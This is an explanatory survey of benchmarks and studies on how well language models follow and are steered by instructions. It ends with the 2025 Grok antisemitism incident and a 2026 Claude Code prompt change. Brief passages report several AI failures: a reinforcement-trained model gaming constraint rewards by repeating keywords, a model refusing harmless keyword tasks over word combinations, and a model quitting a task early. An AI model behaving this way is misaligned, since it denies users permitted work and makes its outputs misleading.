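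When a model is trained on many paraphrases at once, each paraphrase produces a gradient, which indicates whether to raise or lower each parameter. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the parameters, at least two paraphrases' gradients had opposite signs. If three gradients would change a parameter by +2, +2 and −1, ordinary training averages them to +1, whereas Sadrieh's method drops the minority direction and uses +2. When all of a model's parameters were trained this way, the variance between wordings for individual examples fell by nearly half, with little loss of accuracy. Other training methods improved accuracy but did not reliably reduce this variance. Customers of commercial models can't use either form of training themselves, but they can correct spelling, remove stray formatting and include a solved example.

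### Benchmark scores and steering

A benchmark tests whether a model still finds a known right answer when the wording changes. A developer who steers a model also needs to know whether an instruction still has the same effect when someone rewords it. Typos in customers' messages might reduce an assistant's accuracy from 79% to 74%, even though it still keeps every reply under fifty words as instructed. A reworded length instruction might fail half the time while the answers stay correct, and a test of accuracy alone would miss this.

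The main results of *Brittlebench* mostly measure accuracy, because the researchers altered the questions and kept the instruction about the answer tag the same. The likely exceptions are the cases where padding led a model to break that instruction by leaving its answer outside the tag. A judge that accepts such an answer gives a fairer measure of the model's ability to answer the question, as Hua and colleagues argue. But if a developer's software reads only the tag, a correct answer outside it is still a failure, and the judge's score would not show it.

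A grammar can enforce a tag, but not most of the other things developers ask for. Testing whether a model still follows those other instructions after they are reworded is easiest if a program can check the output.

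## Instructions whose fulfilment software can check

An instruction is verifiable if a program can check whether a response follows it, as with "write more than 400 words". The program applies the same rule every time and can score thousands of responses with little computation.

### IFEval

IFEval, a benchmark from Google, made software-checked instructions a standard test. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with 541 prompts containing instructions of 25 types. The types cover keywords, length, language, formatting, capital letters, punctuation, and how a response starts or ends. A prompt might ask for exactly five bullet points, no commas, or a postscript.

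One prompt asks for the name, location and year of the first artificial ice rink, then adds "Use less than 487 words." A response of about ten words passed the check, but almost any sensible answer would have passed without the instruction. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, found that four small models satisfied about 10% of IFEval's format instructions even when the prompts omitted them, for example by happening to write a sentence without commas.

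IFEval has a strict and a loose score. The strict score checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. If the instruction is to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the phrase in bold, the extra asterisks can make the response fail. The loose score also checks versions with the asterisks, first line or last line removed, and the response passes if any version does. This prevents an introduction such as "Sure, here it is:" from causing a failure, but it can also let a response over the word limit pass, because deleting a line makes it shorter.

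Each score is also calculated both per instruction and per prompt. A response that follows two of a prompt's three instructions counts as two successes out of three at the instruction level, but as a failure at the prompt level. In 2023, under strict scoring, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions but followed every instruction in only 76.9% of the prompts. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored 55.8% and 43.1%.

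Scores on IFEval are now close to the maximum, which leaves little room to distinguish the best models. LLM Reference, a site that collects developers' published results, lists a strict prompt-level score of 96.5% for Sarvam-105B in November 2026.

### IFBench

A model may do well on IFEval partly because it was trained on the same 25 types of instruction. Nvidia, for example, used IFEval's list to generate training examples for its Nemotron-4 340B model. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test whether models also follow unfamiliar instructions. Its 300 prompts combine real users' requests with 58 new constraints, such as writing every few words in French, keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, or using every standard punctuation mark.

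On IFBench, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%, although some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's constraints. The gap alone can't establish this, because they also deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench.

One of their training experiments gives clearer evidence. They trained a model on instructions with one range of numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, and tested it on another, such as limits of 1 to 20. It did consistently worse than a model trained on the same range as the test. Both ranges require the same skill, so the skill the model learned was partly tied to the numbers it was trained on.

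The researchers also used the checking programs to train models by reinforcement learning, rewarding a response for each constraint it satisfied. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model. AlpacaEval 2 measures the general quality of responses.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
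| Rewards for constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rewards for constraints and general quality | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

Training a model to follow constraints also improved its compliance with those in IFBench, which were not in the training data. Using a greater variety of constraints in training helped, as did putting several in each prompt. But the model became worse at answering the request itself. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and required the answer to contain certain keywords, have at least 972 words and highlight six sections. A model trained this way repeated the keywords in bold instead of answering the question.

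To reduce this side effect, the researchers added a reward model to assess whether the response answered the request. If a response satisfied a constraint, its reward rose by 1 when the reward model scored it above a threshold and fell by 0.5 when it didn't. This restored most of the general quality but eliminated about three quarters of the gain on IFBench. A high score on checkable instructions therefore doesn't by itself show that a model's responses are useful.

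### Hundreds of keywords at once

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale to test much longer lists of instructions. The model has to write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 specified words. Each word is a separate instruction and must appear exactly as given, so "accountable" does not count for "accountability". The researchers tested 20 models, with five runs at each list length.

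| Model | 10 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| o3, high effort | 100% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| Grok 3 | 100% | 98.8% | 86.2% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

The scores declined in three ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 stayed close to perfect up to 150 words or more, then fell quickly. GPT-4.1 declined fairly steadily. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout lost most of their accuracy early and then levelled off. At 500 words, nearly all the errors were omissions rather than wrong forms of a word.

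Models also tended to favour words near the start of the list. With 100 words, GPT-4.1 mini's error rate in the last third of the list was 3.4 times its rate in the first third. By this measure, there was almost no bias in short lists. The bias was generally strongest at about 150 to 200 words and weaker in longer lists, where models missed words throughout. Putting important instructions first may therefore help with lists of moderate length.

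Some failures may reflect how little a model wrote. When asked to include 500 keywords, o3 produced only about 1,500 tokens, so about every third word would have had to be a keyword to fit them all in. Its reports also became less coherent. The researchers retried prompts when a model refused, wrote a bare list or produced an incoherent report, so the scores leave out some failures that a real application would encounter.

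In May 2026, Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI applications, repeated the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. It first reproduced the original results on three older models, to within about 10 percentage points at 500 words. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize expanded the vocabulary to 10,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, except for a dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000.

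The newer models also failed in other ways. Opus 4.7 refused some requests, apparently because a safety filter reacted to combinations of words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". With very long lists, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output limit on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that the report was too long to complete. Arize made only 92 requests to GPT-5.5, so the model's exact limit is uncertain, but the improvement over 2025 is too large to be noise.

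Arize concludes that developers can now put thousands of detailed instructions in one prompt, but acknowledges that including words is only a proxy for following other kinds of instruction. Including many keywords is easier than following many rules about a response's length, tone or structure. A model can give each keyword its own sentence, and adding one rarely prevents it from adding another, whereas the other rules all apply to the same text.

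### Following every instruction

Even a score of 99% on 5,000 keywords means that about 50 are missing. An application often needs the model to follow every instruction, and small failure rates multiply. If each of ten instructions succeeds 95% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

For a model to follow all ten instructions in 95% of its responses, it would have to follow each one about 99.5% of the time. This assumes that the failures are independent. A model that follows each instruction 95% of the time would follow all ten in 95% of its responses if the failures always occurred together, but in only 50% if no two failures ever occurred in the same response.

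Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested whether multiplying the success rates of individual instructions predicts how often a model follows all of them at once. They took 216 writing tasks from IFEval and added between one and ten compatible instructions to each. Their predictions for ten instructions were off by an average of 34 percentage points when they used rates measured for each instruction on its own, but by only 2 points when they used rates measured with all ten present.

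The failures were therefore close to independent, but each instruction became less reliable when combined with others. A developer who tests instructions one at a time and multiplies the results will probably greatly overestimate how often a model follows all of them together. In a similar test of two 2024 models on code, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept its lines within a length limit 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 20% of the time with five other rules. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate fell from 97% to 2%.

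*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) found similar behaviour in newer models, using prompts with up to 12 instructions of 36 types. In one prompt, the model must write an essay on renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, contains no word longer than eight letters and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". The share of responses that followed every instruction fell below half at seven instructions for GPT-5.5, at six for Opus 4.7, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

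Across all the models, the average success rate for a single instruction fell by about 8% of its value with each instruction added:

average success rate = 72% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

where k is the number of instructions. With eight instructions, the formula gives 41%. Failures of different instructions had an average correlation of only 0.067, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always occur together. Most of the correlation came from instructions that depended on the same feature of the text. For example, a wrong number of sentences can break two rules at once.

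The averages can be misleading. If every instruction had an independent 41% chance of being followed, models would follow all eight less than 0.1% of the time, but the actual figure was 5.7%. This is probably because the average mixes strong and weak models, and the strong ones account for most of the complete successes. The assumption of independence also fits some models better than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall rate for whole prompts was only 2.7 percentage points below its rate for single instructions, compared with 34 points for Llama 3.1 405B. Gemini put its answer inside the required tags only 47% of the time. When the tags were missing, the program scored the entire output, which could make several instructions fail together.

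Vasileva concludes that models stop following instructions reliably beyond five or six instructions. That limit applies to this set of instructions, which is difficult, since the models failed 29% of prompts with only one instruction. GPT-5.5 could include nearly all of 5,000 requested keywords, but it failed more than half of the prompts with seven instructions from this set. The number of instructions alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard a prompt is.

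In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) tried to define a standard unit of difficulty using only one kind of instruction, a rule to replace one word with another in meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, an older model, could apply about 37 such rules with 95% accuracy. When every word in the text needed replacing, the limit fell to about 18. A model's capacity therefore depends on how often it has to apply the instructions, even when the instructions are identical.

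Instructions can also conflict. Vasileva discarded impossible combinations, which made up about 98% of the random combinations of 12 instructions. Most system prompts are never screened this way. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), some pairs of instructions succeeded together less often than they would have if they were independent, and a requirement to use JSON appeared in more of these conflicts than any other instruction. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 96% of instructions when given one at a time and 59% when given 20 at once. For GPT-5 mini, the rate fell from 94% to 21%.

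A few remedies exist, but their effects are modest. Vasileva found that asking a model to plan before responding made no difference. Having it correct its own response, or taking the best of five attempts, allowed only one or two more instructions before performance collapsed. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, revised the model's responses, which raised the success rate by up to 7 points with two instructions and up to 4 with ten. They also developed a tool that scores how much the instructions in a prompt conflict, so that developers can find and remove the conflicts.

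Rearranging the instructions is unlikely to help much. Their order made almost no difference in Vasileva's tests. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Eliav, who tested between 10 and 160 rules in different formats, placed in either the system prompt or the user's message. With 80 rules, almost every response broke at least one, regardless of format or placement.

### Rewording or reversing an instruction

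IFEval usually tests each instruction in a single wording. Dong and colleagues' IFEval++ presents several close variants of the same task, which paraphrase the prompt, restructure the constraint or add distracting text. A model gets credit only if it succeeds on every variant. Kutomanov reports that scores fell by up to 61.8% of their original value, which would reduce a score of 80% to about 31%. GPT-5's score fell least, by 18.3%.

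As in *Brittlebench*, random variation between runs may account for some of the fall. A model with a 95% chance of success on each wording would pass all five variants only 77% of the time, a relative fall of 19%.

An instruction can also fail because it contradicts what a model usually does. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave five Qwen3.5 models ordinary tasks with unusual instructions. The models had to choose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to an arithmetic problem. Using only the questions that a model answered correctly under normal instructions, the researchers measured how often it gave the same answer when told not to.

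| Parameters | Told to choose a wrong answer | Told to give the opposite sentiment | Told to double the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 96% | 96% | 61% |
| 2 billion | 98% | 90% | 22% |
| 4 billion | 81% | 29% | 20% |
| 9 billion | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| 27 billion | 4% | 3% | 18% |

Each column comes from one of the three datasets for that task. The smallest model answered 70% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and almost always gave the same correct answer when told to choose a wrong one. An accuracy test would count these answers as successes, even though they violate the instruction. Larger models generally followed the instruction, but the 27-billion-parameter model followed it less often than the 9-billion one on this set of arithmetic problems. The arithmetic figures for the two smallest models are based on few problems, because those models could solve fewer than 10%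 of the set.

Wording mattered most for the medium-sized models. When asked for the opposite sentiment on financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model ignored the request 57% of the time on average across three wordings. The standard deviation was 47 points, so the best and worst wordings must have been more than 80 points apart. Yet the model's ordinary accuracy on the same texts varied by only about 1 point.

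The researchers had turned off the models' thinking and asked for the answer alone, so the models could not write down the normal answer before reversing it. This may have made the task unusually hard. For the multiple-choice and sentiment questions, the program also read the answer from token probabilities, which may not match what a model would write. But it read the arithmetic answers from complete responses, and there the smallest model still did much worse than the largest.

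### Prohibitions

Developers often tell a model what to leave out, such as a competitor's name. Recent models are good at avoiding specified words. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided banned keywords more than 99% of the time, while five open-weight models did so 75% to 91% of the time.

Models also seem to follow prohibitions reliably when given other tasks or instructions at the same time. Kutomanov reports an experiment by Mittal that combined IFEval's format instructions with tasks of increasing difficulty. Overall compliance fell by 2% to 21%, and by up to 50% for instructions about the end of a response, but compliance with prohibitions hardly fell. Vasileva likewise found that a ban on a letter was one of three instructions largely unaffected when others were added. A model can apply such a ban one word at a time, but it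 has to keep count to follow a rule about the number of sentences.

High scores on instructions to avoid a word can exaggerate a prompt's effect, because most responses would not have contained the word anyway. A fairer test would ban words the model often uses. If a single violation would be serious, a developer can have a program search each response for the word before the user sees it.

Broader prohibitions are harder to follow. The same models in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* succeeded 66% to 79% of the time when told to avoid unsubstantiated superlatives, such as calling a product the best without giving evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been almost perfect at avoiding keywords, scored 71% and 75%. To obey, a model has to judge whether the text supports the claim, which it can't do just by matching words.

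### Instructions that need judgement

Many instructions in real applications call for this kind of judgement. A system prompt may tell a model to be tactful with upset customers, or to offer a refund only if the complaint seems justified. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many of the constraints people actually use are hard to check automatically, and that a test limited to easily checked ones can seem contrived. For example, software can easily check whether every third word is in French, but a customer service department has no use for that requirement.

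Researchers usually use another language model to score instructions that software cannot check, and that model may make mistakes of its own. Harada and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o judge responses that a program had already checked. When prompts contained five instructions, the program found that 57% of responses followed all of them, while GPT-4o put the figure at 82%. With ten instructions, the figures were 21% and 66%, so GPT-4o's overestimate grew from 25 to 45 percentage points as the models failed more often. Newer judges may do better, and the error may be smaller for tone, since language models are poor at counting words or letters.

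*AGENTIF* (2025) tests models on instructions for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The instructions average 1,723 words and contain about 12 constraints each. Some constraints concern style or format, some concern tool use, and some apply only under a certain condition. Kutomanov notes that even the best model tested fully followed fewer than 30% of these instructions. Models had the most trouble with tool descriptions and complicated constraint structures.

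A model can score 30% while following most of its instructions. If it had an independent 90% chance of following each of 12 constraints, it would follow all of them only 28% of the time. *AGENTIF* recommends splitting a long task into several smaller ones with shorter instructions. The model then has less to track at each step, but the whole task still succeeds only if every step does.

AdvancedIF, another benchmark that Kutomanov describes, has 1,645 conversations written by experts, some of which test the requirements of a system prompt. A judge model scores each response against a checklist of up to 20 criteria, and the response passes only if it meets them all. GPT-5 passed 77.9% on average. The large difference from the *AGENTIF* result shows how much scores depend on the choice of prompts. Reinforcement learning with the same checklists as a reward raised Llama 4 Maverick's score by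 6.7 points, so this kind of training isn't limited to instructions that an ordinary program can check.

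## Asking for a personality, an opinion or a style

A request to sound cheerful, or to argue as a conservative would, has no single correct response that a program can check for, so researchers score many responses for a quality such as agreeableness or formality and measure how much the prompt changes the scores. A large change doesn't always mean the prompt steered the model well, because the model may have gone further than requested or changed in some other way too.

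### Measuring a change of personality

Miehling and colleagues define prompt steering as a shift away from a model's baseline profile. They used that definition to build a benchmark of 32 traits, including extraversion, narcissism, political conservatism and the belief that the ends justify the means. For each trait, they took statements from an Anthropic dataset. For example, "It is important to be kind" expresses agreeableness, and "I am cold and aloof" expresses its opposite.

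The researchers measured the baseline by showing a model a statement, asking whether it was something the model would say, and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They used statements from both ends of each trait so that a model that tends to answer "yes" would not automatically score as agreeable. They then steered the model by putting other statements from one end of the trait into the system prompt, under the words "You abide by the following principles", and asked the same kind of question again.

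The answers produce a profile with scores between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means that the model nearly always answers as someone with the trait would. The index for steering towards the trait is

γ⁺ = [W(p, p̂⁺) − W(p⁺, p̂⁺)] / W(p̂⁺, p̂⁻)

Here p is the baseline profile and p⁺ is the profile after steering. The extremes p̂⁺ and p̂⁻ are the profiles of a model that always answers in favour of the trait and one that always answers against it. W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The index measures how far steering moves the profile towards p̂⁺, as a share of the whole range. A matching index, γ⁻, measures movement towards p̂⁻.

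Suppose a model's baseline scores average 0.7 and the extremes are at 0 and 1. If steering towards the trait raises the average to 0.85, the distance to the upper extreme falls from 0.3 to 0.15, so the index is 0.15. If steering away lowers the average to 0.3, the distance to the lower extreme falls from 0.7 to 0.3, so the index is 0.4.

The table shows the average movement on personality traits when the system prompt contained one steering statement.

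| Model | Towards the trait | Away from the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Phi-3 medium | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Granite 13B | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Granite 7B | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Every model moved further away from the traits than towards them. Much of this comes from the baselines. Without steering, Llama 3 8B already scored 0.98 for agreeableness and 0.97 for openness, so a prompt could hardly raise either. Its baselines on all 32 traits average about 0.75, which leaves three times as much room to fall as to rise. Granite 13B had almost as much room to fall, with baselines averaging 0.72, but a steering statement moved it away from the personality traits less than a third as far as it moved Llama 3 8B.

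Adding more statements usually moved a model further, though the more capable models levelled off after fewer. Phi-3 medium sometimes moved back towards its baseline as the list grew. Miehling and colleagues suggest that a long list of unpleasant principles may resemble a known attack in which a user fills the prompt with examples of bad behaviour, and that some models may have defences against that attack.

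The researchers also checked a few responses in ordinary prose. When asked whether it often starts arguments, Llama 3 8B first replied that it was an AI assistant and did not argue with people. When the system prompt included one sentence about ignoring other people's needs, it replied that it loved "to stir the pot". A single sentence can change a model's manner, at least in a short exchange.

The six models are small and date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current commercial models. The benchmark also scores only one trait at a time, because the dataset labels each statement for a single trait. If a prompt for agreeableness also made a model more likely to accept false claims, these scores would not show it.

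### Adopting a group's opinions

*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can answer as members of a particular community would. It uses 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit forums, such as r/Parenting and r/Childfree. For each pair, GPT-4o read comments from both forums, wrote multiple-choice questions about topics the forums shared, and marked the answer each forum would favour.

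The best of 13 models agreed with these labels about 65% of the time. For most models, 12 sample responses from the community on the same topic worked better than samples on other topics. The two Claude models did best when given only the forum's name, perhaps because they had already learned a lot about Reddit. Results also varied widely by subject. On abortion, Qwen2.5 32B scored 81% and Llama 3.2 3B scored 28%.

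Chen and colleagues compare the 65% with 81% for human experts, but the comparison is doubtful. The 81% appears to come from a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.815, which is not the same as accuracy. The human annotators also chose between only two answers, and the researchers dropped responses about forums the annotators did not know. GPT-4o produced the labels from a sample of comments, so a model could be marked wrong where it judged a community more accurately than GPT-4o did.

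### Separating a missed target from side effects

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) designed a test that can detect unwanted changes. The models rewrote passages from news articles, novels, Reddit posts and film synopses. A program scored each text on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The researchers rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1, so that each text is a point in a four-dimensional space and the goal of each rewriting request is another point.

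A simple example of the scoring uses only reading difficulty and length. A user wants a text to be harder to read but not longer.

| | Reading difficulty | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Goal | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Model's rewrite | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The steering error is the straight-line distance from the rewrite to the goal. The rewrite is 0.1 too low on difficulty and 0.4 too high on length, so the error is

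√(0.1² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.41

Chang and colleagues split this error into miscalibration and orthogonality. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the distance requested. The user wanted difficulty to rise by 0.4 and the rewrite fell 0.1 short, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Orthogonality is the error at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the distance the text moved. The text moved 0.3 in difficulty and 0.4 in length, a total distance of 0.5, so orthogonality is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Orthogonality ranges from 0, when the text moves exactly in the requested direction, to 1, when it moves only at right angles to it.

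A program that checked only whether the text had become harder would pass this rewrite, even though the text changed mostly in ways the user did not want.

Chang and colleagues treat orthogonality as a measure of side effects, but it also rises when a model makes the requested changes in the wrong proportions. Suppose the user wants difficulty and one other attribute to rise by 0.3 each, and the model raises only difficulty by that amount. Orthogonality is then 0.71, even though the model changed nothing the user wanted to keep. This matters for the main test, where every request concerned three of the four attributes.

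The main test had 64 texts with 32 goals each. The prompts used phrases such as "slightly more formal" or "much longer", and the scoring allowed for the vagueness of those words. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. GPT-4.1 had the lowest error of any model, at 0.429. Larger models made changes closer to the requested size, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Orthogonality, which measures movement away from the requested direction, hardly improved with size. The best median was 0.718, or about 46 degrees off. The results were similar for the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models tested, and for OpenAI's small reasoning models from 2024 and 2025.

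Some of the error came from models changing attributes together. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to make a text harder to read without changing its formality, the text usually became more formal too. Difficult texts are often formal, but they don't have to be, since the reading score depends on the length of words and sentences and the formality score on the mix of parts of speech. The model's median error was 0.404 when asked to move both attributes in the same direction and 0.535 when asked to move them in opposite directions. A developer who wants legal advice in a chatty tone, or a children's story in solemn prose, should therefore expect larger errors than one who wants a common combination.

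#### Better prompts and repeated attempts

Chang and colleagues then tried to reduce the errors of Llama 3.1 8B. They tested prompts that explained how to make each change, asked the model to explain its edits first, or told it not to change anything else. Median miscalibration fell the most, from 0.667 to 0.444, when the prompt added specific instructions and left out the line about not changing anything else. Some prompts with that line reduced orthogonality, but it stayed high with every prompt. Warning a model against side effects may therefore weaken the requested change without doing much to prevent the side effects.

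Best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N versions and a program keeps the one closest to the goal, worked better. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1 achieved with one. The model could evidently produce better rewrites, but rarely did so on the first attempt. After that, each doubling of the number of attempts reduced the error by at most 0.031. The method needs a program that can score the result, which is easy to write for length and much harder for tact.

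#### Training on the steering error

The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, rewarding smaller steering errors more highly. To keep the problem simple, they used only reading difficulty and formality, and each request concerned only one of them. The scores below are averages on texts not used in training. They aren't comparable with the medians from the main test.

| Method | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
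|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Reward for low miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Reward for low orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Reward for low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the full steering error reduced it by 60%, much more than 128 attempts did. The gain came entirely from better calibration. Training to reduce only one half of the error made the other half worse. For example, a model trained only to avoid side effects almost eliminated them but ended up further from the goal than before training.

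Orthogonality rose slightly with the full reward, from 0.147 to 0.160. The earlier figure makes the untrained model look better than it was, because the model copied the original text unchanged in 13% of cases and a copy has no side effects. Assuming the copies were scored as zero, orthogonality averaged about 0.17 for the texts that the untrained model did rewrite. By that measure, training left side effects about the same while making the model much more likely to edit.

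Chang and colleagues also report that training helped the model treat difficulty and formality independently. Average orthogonality, where lower is better, rose from 0.216 to 0.322 for requests that moved both attributes in the same direction and fell from 0.330 to 0.317 for requests that moved them in opposite directions. The gap closed mainly because the model got worse at the easier requests.

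### One prompt on six models

A model's advice on quitting smoking can depend on who seems to be asking. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) put four questions from 12 invented users to six commercial models. The users ranged from a 16-year-old who had just started smoking to a 68-year-old retired pharmacist. A program checked each answer for seven kinds of fact, including nicotine replacement, prescription medicines and withdrawal symptoms.

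Without a system prompt, every model named prescription medicines less often to teenagers than to older users. GPT-5.5 named them in 22% of its answers to teenagers and 88% of those to the 40- and 68-year-olds. Five of the six models also gave fewer facts to users who claimed expertise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.2 facts for novices and 2.7 for experts. When a lung specialist who secretly smoked asked how to quit, its answer included two of the seven facts and a discussion of shame.

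The researchers then added a system prompt that required the same core facts for everyone but let the model adapt its tone and vocabulary. The prompt listed facts to include and prohibited withholding medicine names because a user seemed young. The table's age gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the age groups told about prescription medicines most and least often. The number of facts excludes a question about quitting during pregnancy.

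| Model | Age gap, before → after | Facts out of 7, before → after | Words, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 → 7 | 4.10 → 4.66 | 194 → 248 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48 → 2 | 3.71 → 5.08 | 199 → 350 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43 → 2 | 5.01 → 5.14 | 1,117 → 456 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 → 10 | 4.41 → 5.77 | 1,123 → 597 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67 → 5 | 4.86 → 6.05 | 453 → 347 |
| Grok 4.3 | 45 → 10 | 6.14 → 5.53 | 622 → 296 |

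The intended effect was large and appeared in every model, but the side effects differed. Both Claude models wrote longer answers and the other four wrote shorter ones, although the prompt set no length. Grok 4.3, which had given the most facts without the prompt, gave fewer with it. Part of that drop was intended, because the prompt ruled out methods without good evidence. The share of Grok's answers that mentioned stopping abruptly without help fell from 56% to 4%. But the share that mentioned health risks also fell, from 83% to 63%, even though the prompt required them. Yousefi and colleagues think Grok compressed its answers too much. A developer who had tested the prompt only on Claude Sonnet would have seen the number of facts rise by more than a third and had no warning that Grok would give fewer.

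In the pregnancy question, models followed the same instruction in different ways. The prompt told them not to recommend nicotine replacement or prescription medicines to pregnant users. Grok mostly stopped naming the prescription medicines, while the other five named them and warned against them. The researchers read a sample of answers and found none that recommended a prescription medicine. The program could not detect this because it counted a medicine's name whether the answer recommended the medicine or advised against it.

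The same weakness affects the results for teenagers. Regulators have not approved these medicines for adolescents, and official US guidance says there is too little evidence to judge treatment at that age. Equal mention rates therefore aren't necessarily the right goal. An answer that names a medicine to a 16-year-old and explains why doctors do not usually prescribe it to teenagers would score the same as one that recommends it. The invented users differed in age, expertise, occupation and smoking history, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one attribute.

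### A few lines with wide effects

Side effects can be much more serious in a public product. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI traced the behaviour to a software update late on July 7 that inserted outdated instructions into the prompt. The faulty code ran for 16 hours, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

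Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced xAI's explanation. The company had run ablations, removing parts of the prompt to see what changed, and blamed three instructions. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in the reply. The third was to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

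None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a developer might use the second or third in a harmless product. Their effect depended on the rest of the input, which includes earlier posts in the thread when Grok replies on X. The line about reflecting the tone favours hateful replies when the thread is full of hatred, and xAI said that Grok had prioritised matching such posts over responding responsibly or refusing. Tests on ordinary threads could have missed this, because the same line produces a friendly reply in a friendly thread.

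The three lines may not be the whole cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that some replies contained Nazi references that no user had prompted, which mirroring alone does not easily explain. xAI had also just changed Grok's public instructions, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Czopek names the model's training and the outside material it gathers as likely factors. Users were meanwhile complaining that Grok had shifted to the right, including one, described by Fortune (2025), who said it had called electing more Democrats "detrimental". Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which concerns the model as well as its instructions.

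Outsiders cannot determine how much each factor contributed, because xAI published no figures from its ablations, and Willison found that the line about offending people did not appear in the company's public record of Grok's prompts. The timing and the ablations are still good evidence that the added instructions mattered, but they don't show that the same lines would have the same effect on a differently trained model.

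A less dramatic but better documented case dates from April 2026. Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, and wanted shorter output in its coding agent, Claude Code. It added a line to the system prompt limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, and the company released the change on April 16.

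Users were already complaining that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic investigated by running a wider set of tests and removing lines of the prompt one at a time. In one test, the length limits lowered performance by 3% on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company removed the limits on April 20. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's long-windedness makes it better at hard problems, so the limits may have cut useful working along with the padding.

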